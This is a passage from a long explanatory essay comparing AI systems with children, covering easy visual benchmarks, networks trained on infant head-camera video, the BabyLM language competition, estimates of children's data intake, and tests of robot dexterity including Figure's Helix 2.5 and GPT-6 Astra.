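Here d_i is the share of children who chose option i, and m_i is the share of the model's attempts that did. Suppose 60 per cent of children choose the right picture, 30 per cent choose a second one and 10 per cent a third. A model with the same shares has a D of zero. A model that is also right 60 per cent of the time, but chooses the second picture 10 per cent of the time and the third 30 per cent, has a D of 0.22.

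On mathematics, sentences and the stories about beliefs, the largest models made mistakes most like those of the ablest children, while the smallest models made mistakes more like those of less able children, who were often younger. This pattern, which looks a little like development, didn't hold for vocabulary or matrix reasoning. Even in mathematics, children found fractions and multiplication relatively hard, while the models did worst at counting the objects in a picture. Children found flat shapes easier to rotate than solid ones, but the models did better with solid ones. Children also found questions about false beliefs harder than questions about what was really the case, whereas the models did about equally well on both.

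A model's overall score is a poor guide to which questions a child of similar ability would get right. The low scores on mental rotation are less of a lasting problem, because other researchers have built specialized vision networks that do it well, and developers have since replaced all three commercial models that Tan and colleagues tested.

### Easy questions, asked again and again

Scores on simple visual tests have risen fast. In January 2026, *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced 388 questions that need hardly any language or general knowledge, such as following one line through a tangle or matching an object to its shadow. Adults got 94.1 per cent right. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, got 49.7 per cent, and in a smaller pilot study it was about 20 per cent behind six-year-olds. Later the same year, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9, according to the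 model card of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* and a copy of its results on the news site ProPakistani. These models could write programs to examine the picture, which a six-year-old doesn't do, so the newer scores aren't strictly comparable with the older ones. On PerceptionBench, another test of basic visual skills, the same two models scored below 60.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Google, tests how dependable models are on easy questions. It has 544 questions, with and without pictures, in 136 groups of one original and three close variants. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph that have no steam rising from them. Four adults tried every original, and the team kept only those that at least three of them solved. The team also included only questions that at least one of a small panel of models from earlier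 in the year had got wrong.

Each model answered every question six times. On a single try, the top five models got between 96 and 98 per cent right. Kelly and colleagues then calculated the probability that a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each:

$$R = \prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

Here c_j is the number of correct answers, out of six, to question j. The fraction is the probability that four answers picked at random from those six are all correct. It equals 1 if the model was right every time and one third if it was right five times, so one wrong answer in 24 cuts the whole group's score to a third. The top five models averaged 85.8 per cent on this measure.

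GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8 per cent on a single try and 92.4 per cent on the stricter measure, which required sixteen correct answers in a row. If its mistakes had been scattered at random, the stricter score would have been only about 70 per cent. It did better because it got a few questions wrong nearly every time and the rest right nearly every time, so its errors mostly reflected a small number of things it couldn't do. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

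None of this shows that people would do better. The adults scored 90.8 per cent on their single try at the original questions, below the best models, even though the team had already dropped the questions that people found hardest. Nobody asked them the same things repeatedly. If their mistakes were random, they would answer sixteen in a row correctly about a fifth of the time.

Among the questions the team first wrote, the adults did worst at mathematics, logic and language and best at vision, while the models did the reverse. Visual mistakes made up 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 per cent) and miscounting (23 per cent). Pictures accompanied 58 per cent of the questions, which would account for much of the visual share but not all of it. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models tested, sorted the mistakes by cause, but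 a second model from a rival company found nearly the same share of visual mistakes.

Extra reasoning did little to fix these mistakes. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its score on the stricter measure rose from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent in mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent in vision. The model probably never extracted the relevant detail from the picture, so more reasoning could not supply it. Better models do extract more. GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9 per cent on the visual questions, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 90.2 per cent.

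Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported a harsher result the same month in *HumanSightBench*. They collected 2,876 visual questions that three ordinary adults had each answered correctly, and counted a question as solved if a model got it right in any of three tries. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the eight models they tested, still solved only 65.6 per cent overall and 27.5 per cent on counting. Yet the same model got 96.8 per cent on a single try at Humanity's First Exam. Much of the difference probably comes from how the questions were chosen, since Su and colleagues threw out those that models already answered reliably. Their result shows that a very good model still fails many easy visual questions, but the score doesn't measure what fraction of ordinary human vision the model has.

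All of these tests use still pictures and answers in words. A toddler watches a scene that keeps changing and has to remember, for example, that the ball is still behind the sofa. Sminchisescu (2026), in *Generalist Open-World Temporal Perception*, argues that machines remain weakest at this. A model may describe a video fluently without keeping track of which object is which, and processing a long input is not the same as having a memory that lasts after the input is gone. The paper argues this rather than measuring it, but tests with photographs do miss this part of a young child's perception.

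### Words from one child's recordings

Until researchers had recordings of a child's experience, they could mostly only speculate about whether a machine could learn from it. The best-known collection is SAYCam, for which three infants, known as S, A and Y, occasionally wore head cameras between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The footage is jerky and repetitive, and much of it shows floors, furniture and the same few toys.

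In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of the recordings from S, covering about one per cent of the child's waking life between 6 and 25 months. They paired each transcribed utterance with video frames from the same moment. One part of the network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance. Training made the two lists more similar if the frame and the utterance came from the same moment, and less similar if they didn't. If "ball" is often said while a ball is in view, the word and the sight of a ball end up with similar numbers.

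The researchers tested the network by giving it a word and four frames and checking whether it picked the frame that matched the word. For 22 categories, such as ball, cat and crib, it was right 61.6 per cent of the time, where guessing would have given 25 per cent. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pictures and captions from the web, got 66.7 per cent. When Vong and colleagues tested their own network on clean pictures of objects that S had never seen, its accuracy fell to about 35 per cent.

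This was good evidence that a fairly general learner can connect some words with things by association alone. But the test covered only a few dozen concrete nouns, and the network received the speech as text, so it never had to pick out words from a stream of sound. The result could also have depended on something peculiar to one household. In 2025 Vong and Brenden Lake examined that possibility by automatically transcribing the whole SAYCam collection, more than 500 hours of recordings from all three children. Networks of several designs learned to match words with objects from each child's recordings, though with varying success from child to child.

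### Blurred vision first

A head camera records a sharper and more colourful picture than a young baby sees. Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, tested whether the difference matters. They trained networks on videos of objects, starting with blurred, nearly grey pictures and gradually adding detail and colour. The networks also learned to give neighbouring frames similar representations, because what is in view rarely changes completely from one moment to the next.

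The order made a difference. Networks that trained on the same range of colours in a shuffled order coped less well with damaged pictures, and those that went from full colour to grey did worst. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks on about 35,000 frames from S's recordings, using infant-like pictures for the first 30 per cent of training and ordinary ones after that. One network then recognised 63.0 per cent of the objects in new frames, against 54.9 per cent after standard training. The gain wasn't universal, and the same network got worse at recognising silhouettes.

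Evidence from humans also supports the idea. Children who start seeing only after cataract surgery, when their eyes are already sharper than a newborn's, can later tell faces apart by their individual features but have trouble noticing changes in the spacing between them. Early blur may force a learner to attend to overall shape because it can't see the details.

Cai and colleagues go further and suggest that depth perception is not innate. During training, their network learned to judge which of two things was closer, and it identified the deep side in three computer-generated versions of Gibson's visual cliff. But random guessing would get all three right one time in eight, and the researchers had also trained the network's final step on labelled examples of depth. That a machine can learn to see depth also doesn't show that animals have to, and Gibson's rats, which were raised in the dark,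 didn't need to learn it.

Mohapatra (2026), in *Simulating Infant Senses with Age-Tuned Networks*, gave small prediction networks input filtered to imitate a baby's senses at each age. At the newborn stage, the network's internal numbers contained no usable information about where a toy was. The blurred input did contain that information, because another network trained directly to find the toy could account for 57 per cent of the variation in the toy's position, but learning to predict hadn't yet extracted it. As the simulated months went by, the network developed a critical period, a stage at which experience has an unusually large effect, although Mohapatra hadn't programmed one. Features of childhood that seem to follow an inherited timetable can therefore come from learning.

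### Predicting the next moment

The most impressive results from children's recordings concern objects, depth and motion. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on BabyView, a newer collection of head-camera video from 34 children aged about five months to five years. Its 868 hours equal roughly three months of one child's waking life.

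The network sees two frames from a video, less than half a second apart. It gets the whole of the first frame, f₁, but only a tenth of the second, f₂, in the form of small square patches scattered at random. It has to fill in the rest. Training adjusts the weights Θ to make the average error over all pairs of frames as small as possible:

$$\min_{\Theta}\ \Big\langle\, \big\lVert f_2 - \Psi_{\Theta}\big(f_1,\ f_2^{\text{masked}}\big) \big\rVert^2 \,\Big\rangle$$

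Ψ is the network, and the double bars measure the difference between its picture and the real one, pixel by pixel. The few patches from the second frame can't show what everything looks like, so the network has to take appearances from the first frame and use the patches to work out how things have moved.

Most networks trained this way need labelled examples before they can do anything useful. Aw and colleagues instead make hypothetical changes to the network's input and examine what it predicts. To find the outline of a cup, they move one patch of it slightly to the left and have the network predict the rest of the scene. If the network has learned how solid things behave, it will predict that the whole cup moves left and the table stays where it is, so the region that moves shows the cup's outline. To follow a point from one frame to the next, they can mark it in the first and see where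 the mark appears in the prediction. They find depth by applying the same method to the views from two eyes, because nearer things shift more between them.

These methods worked without any labels. The network correctly judged which of two points was further away more than 90 per cent of the time. It found objects about as well as some systems trained on large sets of hand-drawn outlines, though not as well as the best one. Its predictions were also nearly perfect in most of a set of short scenes in which a hand pushed, lifted or separated objects. That test was lenient, because the researchers showed the network where the hand would go and counted a prediction as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than the starting frame was.

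They then trained the network on 132 hours from a single child, and it did about as well on most tasks. It still did so when trained on the recordings only once, in roughly the order the child experienced them. Most networks need many passes over shuffled data, which a child doesn't get.

V-JEPA 2, a video version of LeCun's JEPA design, also did nearly perfectly on the scenes with hands when it had trained on its usual large collection. It fell well short when Aw and colleagues trained it on the children's video. A different test method from the one they chose might have produced better results, but their result suggests that a design that works with plenty of internet video won't necessarily work with only the amount a child sees.

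The network has no words, and because it works with only two frames, it can't represent an object that goes out of sight and comes back. Aw and colleagues also didn't test any children. They compared the network with specialised vision systems and assumed that people would be close to perfect. So the network has some of an infant's visual skills, but that doesn't mean it sees as well as an infant does.

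### A child's ration of text

BabyLM, a competition run since 2023, applies the same restriction to language. Entrants may train their models on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child hears by the early teens, or 10 million in a smaller category. The tests include pairs of sentences such as "The dogs near the gate are barking" and "The dogs near the gate is barking", and the model should assign a higher probability to the grammatical one.

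In the first year, the best entries scored about as well on these tests as models trained on trillions of words. A model can evidently learn a good deal of grammar from only as many words as a child encounters, without the built-in grammar that many linguists used to think necessary. But recognising a grammatical sentence requires much less than holding a conversation. Entrants had also trained their models on the same text many times, so in 2025 the organisers limited them to ten passes.

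Training on images as well as text has helped less than one might expect. In the 2024 round, no entry that used both beat the organisers' baseline models. The entries that used more computation generally did better, as Sutton would have predicted.

### Two ways to count the data

People often say that a child learns from far less data than a machine, while LeCun often says that a child gets more, and both are right because they are counting different kinds of data.

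Estimates of how much speech children hear range from about two to seven million words a year, or 10 to 35 million in the first five years. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is between 300,000 and a million times what a child hears in those five years. A 2026 model probably trains on even more. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model trained on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, in addition to the data its predecessor had trained on.

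Now count what comes in through the eyes. Aw and colleagues assume that a young child is awake for about ten hours a day, which makes 18,250 hours, or 66 million seconds, in five years. If each of the million or so fibres in an optic nerve carries about one byte a second, as LeCun assumes in his own version of this sum, the two eyes deliver:

$$6.6\times10^{7}\ \text{s} \times 2\times10^{6}\ \text{bytes/s} \approx 1.3\times10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

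A token of text takes up about four bytes, so 15 trillion of them come to 6 × 10¹³.

| | Child, first five years | 15 trillion tokens of text |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 10 to 35 million | about 11 trillion |
| Bytes | about 130 trillion, through the eyes | about 60 trillion |

By the second count, the child receives about twice as much data as the model. The exact figure means little, because the estimate for the optic nerve could easily be several times too high or too low, and a model that also trains on images receives more data than its text alone.

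The two counts differ because a byte of vision usually contains much less new information than a byte of text. A baby who stares at the ceiling for ten minutes receives more than a billion bytes, but nearly all of them repeat what the first second contained. Text is less repetitive because people write down only what they think is worth mentioning. But much of what they leave out is what a toddler has to know, such as how a blanket moves when someone pulls one corner.

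Neither count therefore settles how efficiently children learn, which depends on what they are learning. The network trained on 132 hours, less than one per cent of a child's waking time in the first five years, learned a useful amount about objects and depth. But a child becomes fluent in a language from a tiny fraction of the words in a language model's training text. Blind children do so from about the same amount of speech as sighted children, after some early delays. Visual data therefore can't make up the difference for them, though LeCun's supporters can say that sighted children make it up by seeing what the words are about. Blind children still differ from language models, because they have touch, hearing and people who respond to them.

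### What would decide between learning and built-in knowledge

The SAYCam and BabyLM results favour learning, at least for the names of common objects and much of grammar. In both cases, a fairly general network learned from child-sized data what many people had thought such data were too poor to teach. Mohapatra's critical period also counts against assuming that every regular stage of development is innate.

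Aw and colleagues' network partly supports both sides. All its knowledge of how things look and move came from the recordings, which counts against the view that such knowledge has to be innate. But the training method also mattered a lot, because the network did much worse with the same video when the researchers hid equal parts of both frames. The researchers also supplied the procedures for getting answers from the network. The one for finding a cup treats an object as whatever moves together, which is close to the notion of an object that Kellman and Spelke thought people might start life with. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution could have wired such procedures into the brain, since they are short enough to fit in a genome, and left the rest to experience.

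Children and models find different things hard, but this is weaker evidence for built-in knowledge. A model that can do fractions but can't count mugs clearly developed differently from a child. It might lack a child's innate systems for objects and number, or it might lack only a child's experience of handling things.

None of these experiments can settle whether children learn an ability or are born with it. If a machine learns something from a child's data, that proves it does not have to be built in, though children might have it built in anyway, and if the machine fails, that proves only that this particular machine was missing something. To settle the question for a living creature, researchers have to control what it sees. In 2023, Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood raised newborn chicks in chambers where the only object was one on a screen, then trained transformers on simulated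 views from inside the same chambers. Both learned to recognise the object from new angles, so the chicks' success on that task is not evidence that they had knowledge the transformers lacked.

Nobody can raise a baby like that, but researchers could run a comparable experiment on neural networks. The existing recordings start at five or six months, by which age babies in laboratory studies already expect hidden objects to go on existing. Researchers would need recordings from the first days of life, which they could blur to match a newborn's eyesight. They would train several networks on these recordings. The networks would be identical except that some would start with systems for objects and number like those Spelke describes. Researchers would then test each network at every simulated age with the displays that psychologists use: the rod behind the block, and the tall object that vanishes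 behind a screen or into a tube.

The best test would be whether a network reproduces the babies' odd failures, such as missing the trick with the tube for months after they notice the one with the screen. If a network with nothing built in went through the same stages at about the same ages, learning would be the simpler explanation. If only networks with something built in did so, or if the others needed years of video to learn what a baby expects at three months, Spelke's side would have much better evidence than looking times alone provide.

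## Can robots learn the dexterity of a six-year-old?

Brooks set four abilities of children as goals for machines, and he has made his firmest prediction about one of them, manual dexterity. In September 2025 he argued that the humanoid robots then under development would not learn it, despite the billions of dollars investors were spending to train them. He thinks their developers are collecting the wrong data. They mostly record how hands move, but much of human dexterity depends on touch.

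Brooks has an interest in the outcome, because his company makes warehouse robots on wheels. Investors have asked him why anyone would bother with them when humanoids are about to take over manual work. But he has worked with robot hands since the 1970s, and others can check his argument.

### Why touch is different

Companies that build humanoids argue that a network given enough examples of people using their hands should learn to use hands too, because networks learned to transcribe speech, label photographs and write text once developers gave them enough examples. Brooks replies that in all three cases people had already put the data into a convenient form, as engineers did when they cut speech into frames. For text, developers use about 50,000 tokens and turn each into a long list of numbers (12,288 in GPT-3), so that words people use in similar ways get similar numbers.

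Writing, telephones and cameras carry words or scenes to someone in another place, but there is no standard way to record what a hand feels, store it and play it back to another hand. As a result, there is no archive of touch comparable to the text and pictures on the internet.

Such an archive would have to hold a lot of data. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, roughly 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. The four types of receptor differ in how quickly they adapt and how large an area they cover. Some respond to the faint vibrations of an object that is starting to slip. Other sensors, in the muscles and tendons, measure stretch and force.

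Brooks describes two films from the laboratory of the Swedish neuroscientist Roland Johansson. In the first, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes about four times as long.

Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right kind of thing. Most learn a policy, which maps the current sensor readings directly to the next movement. He suspects that people instead follow a plan, such as grip, turn, then pull, and use touch to adjust each stage. He expects research on this to take years, and the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

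His claim that learning needs a carefully engineered front end is open to doubt, now that transformers can label images without convolutional layers. The missing data are a harder problem, because nobody has made the recordings a network would need to learn from.

Even so, the films show only that touch makes lighting a match much faster. The woman did light it, although she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand. Surgeons who operate through robots have long tied fine stitches by watching the thread on a screen, with almost no sense of touch. Unlike a robot, they had already learned to use their hands with touch. But a robot with good cameras may still manage more by sight than Brooks expects.

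### How robots learn from demonstrations

The usual design is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. One example is the first version of Helix, made by the Californian company Figure. *Figure Helix (Figure 02)* describes its two parts. A language model with about 7 billion weights processes the images and the instruction seven to nine times a second and produces a list of numbers that sums up the scene and the goal. A much smaller network, with 80 million weights, combines that list with the latest sensor readings and sends commands to the joints 200 times a second. The smaller network issues about 25 sets of commands for every update from the language model, which is too slow to control a moving hand by itself.

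Some earlier models chose each movement from a fixed set of tokens, much as a language model chooses words. Figure's *Helix* argues that this can work for a simple gripper but scales badly to a humanoid. The robot's upper body could move in 35 independent ways, according to The Robot Report, so the small network outputs continuous values instead of tokens.

Training usually begins with imitation. In its simplest form, it adjusts the weights w to make this average as small as possible:

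$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert \pi_w(o_i,\ \ell_i)-a_i\big\rVert^2$$

Here o_i is what the robot's sensors recorded at moment i, ℓ_i is the instruction, a_i is the movement the demonstrator made, and π_w is the network. The double bars measure how far the network's movement is from the demonstrator's. One weakness is that a small mistake can put the robot in a position no demonstrator was in, such as holding a towel by the wrong corner, leaving the network with no example to follow.

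Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, has described how people collect the demonstrations. Often a person moves one robot and a second, identical robot copies the movements. Other developers use a virtual-reality headset with hand controllers. The person repeats a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times. The recordings also need matching instructions, which Figure got by showing each clip to a model and asking what someone would have told the robot to make it act that way.

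Holson lists four things that this method generally fails to capture. The person can't feel the forces at the robot's wrists, has little control over its fingers beyond opening and closing them, and gets no sense of touch. The fourth is precision, and he guesses from videos that the robots are accurate to between one and three centimetres. Towels and T-shirts suit them because a pinch is enough to lift and spread cloth, a camera can see whether the grip is good, and an error of a couple of centimetres hardly matters.

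Controlling a robot by hand is slow, so some companies now record people instead. Tesla's workers have worn helmets and backpacks with five cameras while folding shirts and picking things up. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that first-person video from people's homes taught Helix to walk to places on spoken command, without any robot demonstrations. But walking to a place requires much less of a robot's hands than a task such as laying a table.

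Variety in the data matters as well as quantity. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, trained versions of its π0.5 model with different parts of the data left out. The full model followed instructions correctly 94 per cent of the time in tests that differed from its training. A version trained without the recordings of stationary robots in many other homes and rooms did so 33 per cent of the time.

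### Holson's household tasks

Holson has proposed a humanoid Olympics, with medals, made up of fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old can do. In one, the robot has to hang up a man's dress shirt that starts with a sleeve inside out, and do up at least one button. In another, it has to clean peanut butter off its own hand. Brooks says that anyone who reads the list can easily think of fifteen or thirty more tasks that have little in common with those on it.

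Robots that weren't humanoids did some of these tasks within months of his essay. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that its two-armed robots with simple grippers had washed a greasy frying pan, made a peanut butter sandwich, used a key and turned a sock inside out. They couldn't do the dress shirt task because the gripper was too wide to go up the sleeve. The robots still failed often, even though the company had trained its model on demonstrations of each task.

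These results are evidence against the view that such tasks require a good sense of touch. They are weaker evidence of general dexterity, because a child who can wash a pan doesn't need hundreds of demonstrations before washing a bowl. Google DeepMind's robot arms had also learned to tie shoelaces by 2024, but only after people had demonstrated it thousands of times.

In Figure's video *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, two humanoid robots do similar housework, hanging up clothes and making a bed in under two minutes. A video of one success isn't enough to judge how often the robots fail, and hanging up a garment is easier when its sleeves aren't inside out.

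### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure published much better evidence on 17 September 2026. It tested a new model, Helix 2.5, on three chores in thirty rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where it had never collected data. Park (2026) describes the test and the company's results in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a Korean summary of Figure's own write-up.

Figure first trained the model on Index, its collection of data on human behaviour. It then trained a separate version for each of the three chores, using examples of that chore from other places, and changed nothing after that. The robot used the sofas, beds and tables it found in each home, along with toys, towels and bedding that weren't in the examples. Staff scattered the toys and crumpled the towels before each attempt. An attempt failed if the robot folded a towel but didn't get it into the basket, or if a person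 had to step in for safety. There were also time limits, such as one minute per toy and three minutes per towel.

For comparison, Figure trained the same network on the same examples but without Index.

| Chore | Requirement | Without Index | Helix 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | all 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Folding towels | all four folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
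| Making a bed | two pillows and both sides of the duvet in place, duvet spread flat | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Only the training on Index differed between the two columns, so the data on people must have helped a great deal. The network can't simply have learned the chores from Index, since none of the three made up more than 1.90 per cent of it, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). The article also reports that the evaluation was blind, presumably meaning that the judges didn't know which model controlled the robot. But Figure chose the homes, the chores and the rules, and nobody outside the company has repeated the test.

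The company calls the result "zero-shot" because the homes and objects were new to the robot, but it had already practised the chores. The robot was also slow, taking more than five minutes to fold four towels in one demonstration, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). The same article describes a more encouraging moment, when the robot missed the last object on the floor and tried again from another angle.

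The Chinese technology site GeekPark collected rivals' unimpressed reactions in *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). Tony Zhao, who runs Sunday Robotics, another maker of household robots, wrote that useful work takes reliability as well as generalisation, and this robot failed nearly half the time. Nikolai Ensslen, who is also developing humanoids, took the failures as proof that imitation doesn't generalise at all. That is too harsh, because a robot that makes two thirds of the beds in homes it has never entered has generalised to some extent, and more than the version without Index, which barely generalises. GeekPark's reporter remarked that the thirty homes still looked rather like well-lit show flats.

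Figure expects more data to fix most of the failures. It trained models on four amounts of Index data, each double the one before, and the error in predicting the robot's next movement fell smoothly as the data grew. The results from the three smaller amounts could be used to predict the error for the largest very closely. This is a good reason to collect more data, but a robot can get better at predicting movements without getting much better at finishing chores. The effect of lower prediction error on a chore depends partly on how many steps the chore has.

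### Ten steps in a row

Suppose a chore has n steps, the robot gets each one right with probability p, and a mistake at one step doesn't make mistakes at the others more or less likely. If a single mistake spoils the chore, the robot finishes it with probability:

$$P = p^{\,n}$$

A robot that gets 95 per cent of steps right finishes a ten-step chore 60 per cent of the time, because 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.60. At 99 per cent per step, it finishes 90 per cent of the time. To finish 99 chores out of 100, it has to get 99.9 per cent of steps right, which is a fiftieth of the error rate at 95 per cent.

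The formula can also estimate the success rate per item from the rate for a whole task. Helix 2.5 put away every toy in 40 per cent of attempts, each with about 14 toys. The fourteenth root of 0.40 is about 0.94, so it would have needed a success rate of only 94 per cent per toy. A 62 per cent success rate with four towels implies 89 per cent per towel. Sunday Robotics reports that its robot folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1 per cent. GeekPark warns that this figure is not directly comparable because each attempt involved a single garment. At a rate of 99.1 per cent, the robot would fold four in a row 96 per cent of the time. Even after this conversion, the comparison is rough because each company chose its own fabrics, rooms and rules.

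Retries can improve the odds a lot. Let q be the probability that the robot notices a mistake and can still undo it. With one retry, the probability of getting a step right rises to:

$$p' = p + (1-p)\,q\,p$$

If p is 0.95 and q is 0.8, then p′ is 0.988, and the robot finishes the ten-step chore 89 per cent of the time instead of 60. The value of q can be high for laundry, because dropping a sock does no harm, but it is close to zero when a robot drops a glass.

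Real mistakes aren't independent of one another, although the formula assumes they are. A robot that can't see well in dim light may fail at every step in a dim home and at none in a bright one. A good average success rate wouldn't help the owner of the dim home, so companies should also report how success varies from home to home.

### GPT-6 Astra at the controls

Figure's robots can do only chores they have practised. A general-purpose model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can attempt any chore that someone can describe, but it can't control a body quickly. In October 2026 a group called the Joint Research Team published an extensive test of the model, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* The group's project page is on the website of SenseNova, the AI brand of the Chinese company SenseTime. The group also has its own GPT-6 system on the leaderboard of one of the benchmarks, so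 it isn't a disinterested judge.

The team tested GPT-6 Astra on twelve simulated benchmarks covering table-top arms, hands with fingers, humanoids, household activities and navigation through buildings. It didn't change the model's weights. Where demonstrations were available, the model first went through them and wrote itself a package of notes, sample movements, pictures and short programs. In each test it then received camera images, chose a movement, received new images and chose again. The team also raised the step limit to as much as ten times the official one.

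With demonstrations and extra steps, the model succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time on several benchmarks. It reached 87.3 per cent on DexJoCo, which tests hands with fingers, and 81.9 per cent on RoboDojo, which includes much precise two-handed work. The extra steps roughly tripled its success rate on RoboDojo because it often detected and corrected its mistakes.

Both advantages would be harder to provide outside a simulator. RoboDojo's official limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of movement, but the model needed an average of 55 minutes of computation to produce it, and the simulation was paused during that time. Demonstrations helped much less when the test differed from the tasks demonstrated.

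One experiment bears on Brooks's idea that people follow a plan and adjust it as they go. It combined GPT-6 Astra with π0.5, which proposed short movements that GPT-6 Astra could accept, change or reject. Under the official limits on RoboDojo, π0.5 alone succeeded 7 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra, using its notes from the demonstrations, succeeded 30 per cent of the time. Together they reached 54 per cent. When GPT-6 Astra only set goals and left π0.5 to carry them out, the success rate was 6 per cent. Planning alone therefore helped little, and the gain came from checking each stage, though with cameras rather than touch.

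The team also tried the model on eight real robots, from single arms to a humanoid. This time the model had no demonstrations, only written information such as joint limits and, on some robots, where to grip an object. An attempt could usually last up to an hour. A person judged the result, and an operator stood by with an emergency stop.

GPT-6 Astra picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 attempts. It folded cloth in two of four attempts on one arm, and a wheeled robot succeeded in 9 of 23 attempts at navigation and search. GPT-6 Astra failed all eleven attempts to insert a plug, across three robots. If it could insert a plug a quarter of the time, the chance of eleven straight failures would be only about 4 per cent, so the true success rate is probably low.

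Brooks would expect a robot to need touch for a task like plugging something in. People line a plug up roughly by eye and then feel for the holes. The model couldn't directly read the load on the robot's joints, and on one arm, two of three attempts ended when it hit something and shut down. On a robot with fingers, some joints stalled during repeated attempts to grip, and the hand heated to 62 °C. That hand didn't complete any grasps until someone wrote out the grips for it. It then picked up a toy in all three attempts.

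Better sight can solve some of these problems. In one task, a robot had to put a flower in a vase, but its wrist camera had no view of the mouth of the vase below the flower. A one-armed robot dropped the flower beside the vase. A two-armed robot moved its free arm until the camera on that wrist showed the mouth of the vase, then put the flower in. Nobody had told it to do this, and people who control robots remotely rarely demonstrate the trick because they can usually see the scene for themselves.

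Speed is the other obstacle. On the humanoid, the model spent about 90 per cent of the time working out what to do, and a single attempt to pick something up and drop it took more than an hour. In a simulated flat where the clock kept running, it correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but by the time it did so, about 90 seconds later, the egg had charred. It also left a refrigerator open for nearly eight minutes while it carried fruit to the table. A six-year-old might do the same, but could shut the door quickly when told it was open.

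### What would prove Brooks wrong

Brooks complained in 2025 that robot hands did one task in a video and generalised badly beyond it. Results from 2026 partly answer that complaint. Helix 2.5 can do a practised chore in new homes, and GPT-6 Astra can attempt new tasks with unfamiliar robot bodies. Brooks's doubts about learning from recordings of people also look too strong, given how much Index helped.

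Brooks's argument about touch has held up much better. Toys, towels and bedding don't need precise handling, and Holson had already explained why cloth can be easy for a robot with no sense of touch. The results on real robots also fit Brooks's view, since GPT-6 Astra did well with rigid objects and failed completely with plugs. They don't prove it, because the model was also slow and sometimes couldn't see what it was doing. The model completed most of DexJoCo's simulated tasks, which involve plenty of contact, but it had demonstrations for them, and simulated contact is simpler than real contact.

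Robot makers are adding touch sensors. Figure's latest humanoid has sensors in its fingertips that detect forces as light as three grams, according to The Decoder, and cameras in its palms for when its hand blocks the view from its head. The company has shown it unscrewing a bottle cap, taking a single pill out of a box and pushing five millilitres out of a syringe. The sensors can help a robot while it works, but videos of people doing the same tasks contain no touch data for it to learn from. Brooks points to a device from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that could help supply this data. A person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed alongside it and moves both together, while sensors in the robot hand record what it touches.

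A decisive test would have to separate touch from the other abilities a task requires. An independent group would choose the homes and buy the objects after the companies had frozen their models. Half the tasks would be ones people do mainly by sight, such as clearing a table, and half would be ones they do largely by feel, such as doing up buttons, inserting a plug, or finding a key in a full pocket. The companies wouldn't know the tasks beforehand, and each robot would get a spoken request and at most one demonstration, as a child might. Six-year-olds would do the same tasks in the same homes to set the standard for success and time.

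Each robot would come in two versions with the same body and amount of training. One would learn only from video, and the other from recordings that included touch. The group would need many attempts, because even 300 successes in a row would only just show that a robot is at least 99 per cent reliable. It would also have to count breakages, since a robot that drops three plates before succeeding on the fourth try hasn't matched a careful child.

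If the version trained on video matched the children on buttons and plugs, Brooks would be wrong. If only the version trained with touch did, he would be right that robots need touch data, though they would have become dexterous sooner than he expects. If both versions could clear the table but neither could do up a button, the companies would have a useful domestic machine without a six-year-old's dexterity.

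## Have systems that pass adult tests reached human-level intelligence?

A machine might have a mind as capable as an adult's even if it can't do up a button. Some researchers think current models have such minds, because they converse well, pass professional exams and prove hard theorems. Others reply that a machine could do all this without being generally intelligent. The two sides debated the question in *Nature* in 2026, and it came up again in September, when the president of OpenAI welcomed reporters to the "AGI era".

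### The exchange in *Nature*

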